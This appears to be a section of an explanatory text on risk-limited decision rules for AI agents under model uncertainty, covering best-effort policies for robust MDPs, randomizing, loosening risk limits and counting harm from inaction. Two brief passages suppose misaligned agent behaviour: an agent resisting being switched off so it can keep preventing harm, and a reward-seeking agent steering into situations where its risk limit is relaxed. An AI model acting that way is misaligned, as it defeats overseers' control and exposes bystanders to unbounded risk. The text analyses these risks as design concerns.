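A designer can also keep the absolute limit as a target and tell the agent to miss it by as little as possible. If the limit is 1 percent and the available policies have worst-case risks of 1.2, 3 and 24 percent, the agent chooses the policy with the 1.2 percent risk. This makes sense for a drone that has to land somewhere.

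The rule can favor randomizing. The robot that has to use one of two new solvents, without knowing which one ruins floors, faces a worst-case risk of 100 percent with either solvent. If it tosses a coin, the risk is 50 percent whichever solvent is the harmful one. Someone who considered both possibilities equally likely would see no benefit in the coin toss, because the average risk is 50 percent with or without it.

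When harm is certain in every policy's worst case, the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to break such ties. A best-effort policy is one that no other policy strictly dominates. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every model in the set and better in at least one.

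In their example, an agent has two actions. The first leads to a rewarding state with an unknown probability between 0 and 50 percent, and the second leads there with twice that probability. In the worst case both probabilities are zero, so every policy has the same worst-case value. But the second action is better in every other model, so always choosing it is the only best-effort policy.

Abate and colleagues prove that if the set is s-rectangular, at least one policy is both best in the worst case and best-effort. Their algorithm first finds the policies that do best in the worst case. If several tie, it keeps those that do best in the best case, and if some still tie, it compares how fast their values change as the model moves away from those extremes.

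They tested the idea on grids where the agent sometimes slips. For each direction, the agent can choose a move with a fixed chance of slipping or one whose chance is no higher and may be lower. PRISM, a standard program, chose the second kind in only 21 to 23 percent of states when the first kind came earlier in its input. With the best-case step, it chose the second kind in every state, and the running time roughly doubled at most.

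Dominance is hard to dispute, but it settles only some ties. For example, neither of the robot's two solvents dominates the other. The best-case step can also choose badly when the goal is to avoid harm. Suppose policy A is harmless in one model and certain to cause harm in all the others. Policy B is certain to cause harm in one of the models where A does, and has a 1 percent risk of harm in every other model. The two have the same worst case and neither dominates, so the best-case step chooses A, although most people would prefer B. That preference depends on how likely each model is, and Abate and colleagues list adding a prior over the set of models as future work.

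### Raising the limit or shrinking the set

If the constraint rejects everything, the designer can raise ε, which accepts more risk within each model, or remove models from the set, which accepts a larger chance that the guarantee is false. In the guardrail example with five theories, the risk limit ε and the confidence shortfall δ are both 1 percent, and the action fails because the cautious set includes a theory that predicts a 40 percent risk. The designer can approve the action either by raising ε to 40 percent or by raising δ to 5 percent, which drops that theory from the set.

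Both changes allow the same action in the same world, but only the first puts the 40 percent risk on record. The second leaves the limit at 1 percent, so only a reader who checks δ will notice that anything has changed. If the excluded theory is true, the owner of the floor faces a 40 percent risk under a rule with a stated limit of 1 percent.

The person who loosens the constraint often doesn't bear the extra risk. The operator gains when the robot can work, while the building's owner, its occupants or the neighbors may suffer the damage. An owner who sees both ε and δ can at least refuse, but bystanders usually can't.

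If new tests rule out a model, the designer can remove it from the set without harm. The designer should be able to say that they would have removed the model even if some policies had already passed, because blocking every policy is not evidence that a model is wrong.

### Inaction and limits that give way

Much of this comes from a disagreement about whether harm from inaction counts. The basic chance constraint counts harm whatever its cause. Suppose a patient has a 1 percent risk of serious harm if a hospital robot does nothing, and a 0.4 percent risk if it gives a drug. With a limit of 0.5 percent, only giving the drug passes, so the constraint requires the robot to act. If the constraint instead compares each policy with abstaining, doing nothing always passes, even if the patient has a 50 percent chance of dying without help.

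The case against counting inaction is that it gives an agent grounds to interfere wherever it predicts harm. It could even give the agent a reason to resist people who try to switch it off, since it can't prevent harm once it is off. The case for counting inaction is strongest when people already rely on the agent, as passengers rely on an autopilot. A designer could count inaction only within tasks the agent has accepted, but would then have to define where each task ends.

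The other disagreement is over whether a limit still guarantees anything if the designer relaxes it whenever no policy passes. With a fixed risk limit of 0.1 percent on each of 100 tasks, the total risk is at most 10 percent. If the agent may take up to 1 percent risk on at most three of the tasks, the bound rises to 12.7 percent, which is still a guarantee. If it may take as much risk as necessary whenever no policy passes, there is no bound. A reward-seeking agent would then have a reason to enter situations where no policy passes, because the limit would no longer restrict it there.

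Defenders of relaxation can reply that a drone in a sudden storm has to do something, and that a limit no action can meet doesn't make the drone any safer. The limit can still apply whenever some policy passes. How much protection this gives depends on how often that happens. If the uncertainty set is so wide that no policy passes in any new situation, an agent in an open-ended world will spend much of its time with the limit relaxed.
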